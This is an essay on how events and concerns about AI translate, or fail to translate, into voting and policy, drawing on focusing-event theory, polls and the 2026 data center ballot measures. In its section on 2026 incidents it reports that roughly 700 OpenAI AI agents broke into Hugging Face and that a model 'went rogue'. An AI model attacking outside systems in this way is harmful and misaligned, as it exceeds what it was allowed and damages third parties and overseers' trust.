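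American voters who fear AI have no equivalent of the German Greens. They choose mostly between two parties, neither of which is known mainly for the issue, and each congressional district elects only one representative. Even if their concern grew as quickly as German concern about climate change did in 2019, it would affect election results much less.

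## Which events have turned quiet concern into political action?

Events have turned concern into political action mainly where an organized movement already had a demand and voters had a way to support it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany passed a law within four months to close all its reactors, while France and the United States kept theirs. In the most alarming AI incident so far, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in brought OpenAI bad publicity, but polls show little sign that it made AI a higher priority for voters.

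### Why attention comes and goes

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. John Kingdon popularized the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transportation policy in Washington. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop separately, and that policy changes when someone connects them during a brief "policy window". A disaster can open that window, but Kingdon thought a disaster rarely had much effect unless people were already uneasy or similar disasters followed.

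Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a potential focusing event more strictly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse could follow, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The book compares several kinds of disaster. A bill on liability for oil spills had been stuck in Congress for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and a version of it became law within 17 months. Hurricanes did more damage but changed policy less, because few groups were campaigning for ways to limit it.

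The economist Anthony Downs described how attention fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores.
2. An event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. Some get discouraged, some get bored, and some find the subject so threatening that they push it out of their minds.
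5. Attention settles at a low level, though any laws and agencies created in the second stage remain.

Downs thought this happened most often with problems that hurt only a minority and come from something that benefits many others. The risk of AI catastrophe fits this description unusually well, since it has no victims yet and comes from a technology that many people find useful.

Four features seem to separate events with lasting effects from those that fade:

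| Event | Visible harm | Someone to blame | Group ready to use it | Simple demand | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Little | The plant's operators and regulators | Antinuclear groups | Stop building reactors | Stricter safety rules |
| Nuclear freeze campaign, 1980–84 | None | Two governments | Peace groups and churches | Stop making nuclear weapons | Pressure for arms talks |
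| *The Day After*, 1983 | Only on screen | Nobody in particular | The freeze campaign | Stop making nuclear weapons | Little that researchers could measure |
| Fukushima, in Germany, 2011 | Yes, in Japan | A government that favored reactors | The Greens | Close the reactors | A full phase-out |
| Extreme weather | Often severe | Nobody obvious | Environmental groups | None in particular | Small changes in opinion |
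| The end of *Roe v. Wade*, 2022 | Yes | The Supreme Court and Republicans | Abortion rights groups | Restore the right | New state laws |

Six well-known cases can't prove that these features matter, and someone who knows how a case turned out can easily find a group that was "ready". The best check is to compare places where the same event had different results.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, and people nearby received less radiation on average than from a chest X-ray. But the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier, so the news closely resembled a story many Americans had just seen.

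In polls by CBS News and The New York Times, the share who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Some of that fall may have come before the accident. At least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington that May, and nearly 200,000 rallied in New York in September. Opponents had already organized before the accident. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the site of a planned reactor in Seabrook, New Hampshire.

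Regulators paused new operating licenses and then tightened the rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. They didn't approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. Orders for American reactors had already collapsed after 1974, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so the accident was not what ended the industry's growth. Utilities also finished many reactors that they had started, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990. The accident made reactors safer and more expensive to build. The marchers had wanted more than that, but these effects outlasted the change in public opinion, and by 2008, 57% approved of building more plants.

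### A movement without an accident

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is the most encouraging precedent for people who want action on AI before a disaster. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand the proposal without knowing about missiles, and local groups could put it to a vote at a town meeting.

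On June 12, 1982, between half a million and a million people marched in New York to support disarmament. No bomb had gone off, but worsening relations with the Soviet Union had helped the campaign. So had remarks that gave it someone to blame, such as when an official in Ronald Reagan's administration told a journalist that most Americans could survive a nuclear war if they had enough shovels to dig shelters.

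In 1982, voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes that August and passed one by 278 to 149 the following May, but the Senate refused in October 1983. A year later Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. He received 59% of the vote, and about 77% of Americans favored a freeze if the Soviet Union joined. If those who voted had the same views as the public, at least

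59% + 77% − 100% = 36%

of them supported the freeze and chose Reagan anyway. That is nearly half of the freeze's supporters. A referendum let them act on that one opinion, while the presidential election also asked them about taxes, the economy and the two men.

The campaign didn't win a freeze. Historians disagree about how much it pushed Reagan toward the arms talks that led to a 1987 treaty with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who surely deserves much of the credit for it.

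About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* in November 1983, but it held their attention for only a few weeks and didn't measurably change their views on policy. It aired three weeks after the Senate vote, so frightened viewers had no bill in Congress to support. Reagan had seen the film in October and wrote in his diary that it had depressed him. A president's reaction could matter more than the brief worry of millions of viewers, but Reagan's diary doesn't show that the film changed his policy.

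### Fukushima and Germany

The Fukushima accident allows a comparison between countries that Three Mile Island doesn't, because the whole world saw it at once. A survey of 47 countries by the polling network WIN-Gallup International found that support for nuclear power fell from 57% to 49%, while opposition rose from 32% to 43%. Only a few governments made major policy changes.

Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s. A government that included the Greens legislated a phase-out in 2002, but in the fall of 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Large crowds protested against the extension. Merkel suspended it three days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in March 2011, and the authorities then shut the oldest reactors. On March 26, about 250,000 people demonstrated in four cities. The next day the Greens doubled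 their share of the vote to 24% in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for 58 years, and went on to lead the state's government. On June 30 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all reactors by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

When the Fukushima accident happened, Germany had a party built around ending nuclear power, a recent phase-out law to restore, and a state election two weeks away. In France both main parties supported nuclear power, and in the United States regulators approved two new reactors within a year. Harm at home can't explain the difference, because the accident did no physical harm in Germany. The timing of the German election was luck, but Merkel would have been under less pressure without the previous 30 years of organizing.

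### When disasters change little

Visible harm from extreme weather has not been enough to transform climate politics. *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (Egan and Mullin, 2012) matched Americans' survey answers to their local weather. For every three degrees Fahrenheit that the past week was warmer than normal, people became about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming, and the effect soon wore off. *Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern* (Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor, 2016) linked surveys to records of storms, floods and other extremes. It also found that recent events had a modest effect, which faded with time.

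Some disasters affect votes. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that support for environmental ballot measures in California was five or six points higher within about three miles of a recent wildfire than much farther away. The effect appeared in Democratic areas but not Republican ones. Residents had to judge for themselves what had caused a fire, and those who already blamed climate change were readier to vote on that belief.

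### What happened after *Roe*

Opinion about abortion hardly moved when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022. Pew Research Center found that 61% of adults wanted abortion legal in all or most cases that March, and 62% did shortly after the decision. Lakshya Jain of The Argument, who compares AI with abortion, nevertheless says that polls gave little warning before "opinion just collapsed" when *Roe* was overturned.

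The importance people gave to abortion changed much more. In Gallup's open-ended question, the share who named it as the country's most important problem rose from about 1% early in the year to 8% that summer. In August, voters in Kansas, a Republican state, voted 59% to 41% against an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the November exit polls, 27% of voters chose abortion as the issue that mattered most to their vote, just behind inflation at 31%.

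Jain is right that polls taken before an event can badly underestimate its political effect. But the ruling that overturned *Roe* took away a right people had relied on for 49 years. Groups on both sides had been organizing for decades, and the two parties had clearly different positions. American voters alarmed by an AI accident would have none of these advantages. The effect of overturning *Roe* also weakened. Abortion was the top issue for 14% of voters in the 2024 exit polls, which offered a different list of issues, and by July 2026 only 2% of voters in Puck's poll put it in their top two. Jain also warned that nobody yet knows AI's political implications.

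### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

Of all AI events, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 has had the clearest lasting effect on opinion. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% two years later. ChatGPT did no sudden harm, but millions of people could try it for themselves.

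The effect of the 2023 statement on extinction is harder to detect in the polls. That April, the month before hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov polled were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% by November, according to YouGov (2023), and 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern might have fallen further without the statement, but it didn't rise lastingly after it. The April figure may also have been unusually high, because an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had made headlines in March.

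Concern about extinction then recovered with no obvious event to explain it. It rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025) and stood at 45% at the start of April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar dip and recovery in the share who think AI does more harm than good. The share who saw more harm than good from AI in their own daily lives rose 11 points in less than a year (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

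| When | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% in April, 43% in November | 40% | |
| Late 2024 | 36% | | |
| 2025 | 37% in March, 43% in June | 31% | 44% in April |
| 2026, before news of the break-in | 45% | 39% | 55% in March |
| September 2026 | | | 53% |

Gallup almost certainly finished its 2026 interviews before most people could have heard of the break-in, since the results were public by late July. The table therefore shows people growing more negative about AI over a year or more, without a single event causing the change. Jobs may be part of the reason. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. The change looks smaller when compared with 2023. In June 2026, 73% told Reuters/Ipsos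 that they worried about increased use of AI, only five points more than three years before (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026).

Governments reacted to the 2023 warnings more visibly than voters did. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and in November 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Few voters had asked for the order, and no large group punished Trump for revoking it.

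### The incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its skill at hacking. Instead, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. A precaution like this makes a poor focusing event because, if it works, there is no damage for the news to report.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 answering both times. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%. The survey could detect a real shift, since it found a 12-point rise in opposition to building data centers nearby. Most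 people seem not to have noticed the Mythos decision, although other news in those months could have hidden a small effect.

In July, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The incident fits much of Birkland's definition because it was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow.

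The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face in stages. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that unknown AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its own models were responsible, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published a detailed account about two weeks later, and the number of agents involved emerged only at the end of August. Gradual disclosure can make a scandal grow, because each new detail brings headlines, but it can also mean that no single day's news is dramatic enough to reach people who don't follow technology.

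Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the second of these happened. Engagious, a company that tests political messages, ran focus groups before and after the full story came out. In late July it told participants that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned about AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August it replaced the warnings with the story of Hugging Face, and both conservatives and liberals became more willing to believe that AI could do catastrophic harm. Most participants were hearing the story for the first time, and many were horrified.

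This is the best evidence that an incident can make catastrophe seem real to people who dismissed experts' warnings. But Engagious changed other parts of the script too, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the test doesn't isolate the incident's effect. Focus groups are also small, and people give a moderator their full attention, which they don't give the news.

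An event can move opinion only among people who hear about it. Roughly,

change in the national figure = share who heard × average change among them.

If 30% of adults heard about the break-in and it worried an extra 10% of them, the share of all adults who are worried would rise by three points, a change that is hard to distinguish from chance in most polls. A focus group can therefore show a strong effect while a national poll shows none, and both can be accurate.

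Nationally, Quinnipiac University Poll called its September result on whether AI does more harm or good in daily life "little changed" from March, though a person could become much more afraid of rogue AI without changing her answer to that question. Quinnipiac also found 73% concerned about human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% told AP-NORC in late September that AI was moving too quickly. Neither release gives an earlier result for the same question, so these figures don't show whether the break-in raised concern.

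By contrast, one of YouGov's September polls carried the headline that concerns about AI were "rising quickly". In another, concern about AI ending humanity had risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 but barely changed among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their rise alone would add about five points to the national figure. But the comparison starts three years before the break-in, and an incident that frightened people whatever their politics should also have raised concern among conservatives, as the story did in Engagious's focus groups. Politics probably explains more of this change than the break-in does.

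### Who used the break-in?

It was easy to find someone to blame for the Hugging Face hack. By early August the hack was a public-relations crisis costing OpenAI millions, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). A critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* objected that OpenAI shifted responsibility from itself to the software by saying a model "went rogue".

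The quickest organized response came from industry. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share open tools for securing software and AI agents. The alliance's founders were frustrated that Hugging Face could not use the best American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. This fits Kingdon's account of people who have a solution ready and attach it to whatever problem is in the news. Here the solution was to make more AI technology widely available, nearly the opposite of what campaigners for a slowdown want.

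Those campaigners lacked a demand as simple as the freeze. Engagious tested a package of six measures, from federal safety tests to export controls on chips, and participants supported the package whether or not they feared catastrophe. Quinnipiac asked about a simpler demand, and 30% of Americans agreed that companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% preferred slowing down. Leaders of AI companies also asked for a slowdown that September, but Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Voters who disagreed with him had no obvious alternative, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

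### More worry without more salience

After *Roe* fell, opinion on abortion stayed the same but the issue's salience rose sharply. Something like the reverse has happened with AI. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction rose by nine points between late 2024 and April 2026, but the technology category in Gallup's open question was at 1% in April, August and September 2026. The break-in may have brought AI to mind for a few more people, but Gallup's figures are too coarse to show it.

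AI can rank above other prominent issues and still be a top concern for few voters. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. That may well be true. AI also ranked above guns and abortion in Puck's July poll, but few voters chose any of the three. Only 4% put AI in their top two issues, far fewer than chose the cost of living.

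Pollsters could find out by repeating the two-issue question that The Argument asked in June, when 6% chose AI. If the share rose to 12% after an incident and was still there six months later, the incident would have changed voters' priorities as well as their fears. If the share fell back within weeks, public attention to AI would have followed the cycle that Downs described for the environment.

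The same June poll hints at which events might produce the first result. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. It isn't clear how many of those voters worked in either industry. But a programmer whose employer has stopped hiring can see AI's effects without waiting for a disaster, and she knows what she wants the government to stop.

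## Why have data centers become a voting issue when extinction has not?

Voters can see a data center, they expect it to raise their electricity bills, and they can vote locally to stop it. They have no comparable vote on extinction. On November 3, 2026, people in ten states voted on 47 local measures about data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and much else online. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the measures and about 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

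Four of those measures were in Wilmington, Ohio, where the city council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning, by about 80%.

### How much did data centers matter?

Most voters in both parties oppose having a data center nearby. In CBS News's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed having one in their community, including 62% of Republicans. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centers in their area, and 8% liked such officials. An AP-NORC poll in September had already found Americans more concerned about AI's environmental impact than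 a year before (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

It is harder to tell whether this opposition affected votes for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes data centers as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Other figures that Lundry collected vary widely with the question:

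| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? (TrueDot) | 57% a lot or some |
| How big a factor were AI and data centers in your vote? (NBC News exit poll) | 56% crucial or major |
| Did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote at all? If so, how much? (TrueDot) | 33% reported an influence |
| How important were AI data centers to your vote? (AP Voter Poll) | About 25% crucial |
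| Which issue mattered most to your vote? (TrueDot) | 3% data centers |

TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October, splitting the sample at random and asking each half one of the two questions about influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably wants data centers to look unimportant, but a random split is hard to slant. Many people evidently call something an influence if the question is worded as if it was one.

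The 3% is hardly more than the 2% who chose AI as their top issue from Puck's list in July. So the main difference between data centers and extinction is that even people who ranked data centers fifth or tenth could vote on them separately from other issues.

The effect of data centers on races between candidates is uncertain. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line against data centers. But only 30% of Americans approved of President Trump in the survey by Kiley and colleagues, so many Democrats would have won anyway. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine suggests that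 Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving Democrats little to attack.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had records favorable to AI. That doesn't by itself show that they lost because of those records. If 85% of all House Republicans had such records, we would expect to find them among about 13 of any 15 members chosen at random.

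### What makes a data center easier to vote on?

**Data centers are nearby.** In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on building data centers across the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. An AI catastrophe would reach every town, so no town has more reason than another to organize against it.

**Data centers affect bills and land.** When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, higher electricity bills came first, at 23%. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists land use and local control, and *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (Brookings, 2026) adds water consumption and a lack of jobs.

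People vote on electricity bills and not on extinction, even though the risk of extinction is the larger expected loss. Suppose a data center would add $20 a month to a household's bill, or $240 a year. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.07% a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, that risk is equivalent to each person losing about $7,000 a year, nearly 30 times the increase in the bill. But people notice a higher bill every month, while they lose nothing from the risk of extinction until the catastrophe happens.

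**A data center has a named owner.** Voters in Ashville, Ohio, overturned their village's deal with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to name too, but nobody knows which company's system might cause a catastrophe, or in which country.

**A local vote can stop a data center.** In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could get a say over a planned data center only by adopting zoning. The measure passed with 53% of 627 ballots and would have failed if about 20 voters had switched sides. Turning a data center away also protects a town even if the company builds in the next county, whereas a town that banned dangerous AI would still be in danger from AI built elsewhere.

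Voters were also more willing to reject data centers than to approve procedures for deciding about them. By Lundry's count, the side favoring restrictions averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers and 79% in votes on specific projects, but 51% on five measures that set up a process without mentioning data centers. The gap may partly reflect other differences, since the votes took place in different towns and some rural voters dislike zoning of any kind. Still, the pattern is discouraging for AI safety campaigners, who usually demand procedures such as safety tests and audits.

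### Do people oppose data centers because they fear AI?

People seem to worry about data centers mostly for reasons other than fear of AI, although some do name that fear. In TrueDot's survey, 15% said their worry about data centers was harm from AI, and the same share named strain on the power grid.

Opposition to data centers can also grow while views of AI barely change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to having a data center nearby rose by 12 percentage points in four months, to 61%. Over the same period, views of AI's impact hardly moved, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

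Some of AI's supporters also oppose data centers. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of people in Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules. Only 29% of them would support a data center within 10 miles of home, while 40% would oppose it.

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that in April, 55% of voters opposed building data centers when the question named AI as one of their uses, compared with 51% when it didn't. This gap may understate how much AI contributes to the opposition, because by then many people would have connected data centers with AI without a reminder.

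Many voters dislike both data centers and powerful AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% expected people to keep little or no control over it. If the voters in CBS's exit poll felt the same, at least 34% of them opposed both data centers and such AI. But about 44% would oppose both if the two opinions were unrelated, so the two majorities don't show that one opinion leads to the other.

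### Which descriptions of AI risk move people?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so a typical person saw each message about three times.

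Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages but can't show whether any of them works. Participants had to choose a favorite even if none of the four would have moved them to act, and the study didn't count signatures or calls to politicians. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Better-written messages might have raised the score for existential risk.

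The low score doesn't clearly support the paper's view that people avoid reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk.

The top score for jobs also needs to be read with caution. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Few people signed when Battiston and colleagues offered them a petition about AI and jobs. Data centers weren't among the six themes, but they produced the landslides. Losing a job is at least as personal as a higher electricity bill, so how concrete an issue is can't be all that matters, and no town had a ballot measure to stop AI from taking jobs.

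### What did the AI campaigns pay for?

Two networks of super PACs campaigned over AI in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, opposes rules that it thinks would hold AI back. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. By early November the network had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to a group that targets Democratic voters and one that targets Republicans.

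On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action wants AI safety rules and received $40 million from Anthropic. At least some of that money came on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Public First Action passed about $24 million to three super PACs.

The advertisements both networks paid for often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one praising a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior." Groups funded by Public First Action also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

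Leading the Future sensibly avoided mentioning AI in its advertisements, since an unpopular industry gains little by reminding voters that it is paying for them. Public First Action's silence about AI is more informative, because most voters agree with the group about regulation. Its strategists apparently thought that other subjects would win more votes. But a super PAC that wants allies in Congress can use whatever message gets them elected, so the group's advertisements don't prove that a message about AI would have failed.

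The networks also spent most of their money before the general election. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores in New York. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

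Candidates were more willing to campaign on AI, but they talked about data centers. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews ran advertisements calling Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and accusing her of caring more about Trump's data center than about people's living costs. Graham, who had received $4.5 million in AI money according to Newsweek, lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost, though Republicans did badly that year with or without AI money.

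### Do concrete worries lead to concern about catastrophe?

Campaigners disagree about whether issues like data centers will make people more concerned about catastrophe or replace that concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues for starting with present harms. It compares AI with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to laws requiring safety tests and outside audits, which would also help against larger dangers. The paper admits that politicians might instead settle for shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

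Others worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correcting for the number of tests, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every condition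 of that experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiment to argue that concerns about AI usually reinforce one another. The results support the weaker conclusion that one concern needn't crowd out another in people's minds. Participants could rate every danger highly, but voters and legislators have to choose which to prioritize. The experiment also tested whether talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms, not whether a campaign against data centers would displace concern about extinction.

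Polls over a longer period suggest that the two concerns are only loosely connected. Between March 2025 and April 2026, opposition to building data centers rose from 14% to 53% of voters in Change Research's surveys, while concern about AI ending humanity rose from 37% to 45% of adults in YouGov's. The fight over data centers clearly didn't stop people from worrying about extinction, but even if it caused the whole increase in concern, a 39-point rise in opposition to data centers produced only an 8-point rise in concern about extinction.

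The laws that a concrete issue produces may matter more than its effect on people's views about extinction. A law requiring safety tests for chatbots could be extended to more dangerous systems. Most local measures on data centers concern land and power, so they do little to make AI safer unless enough places adopt them to slow AI development.
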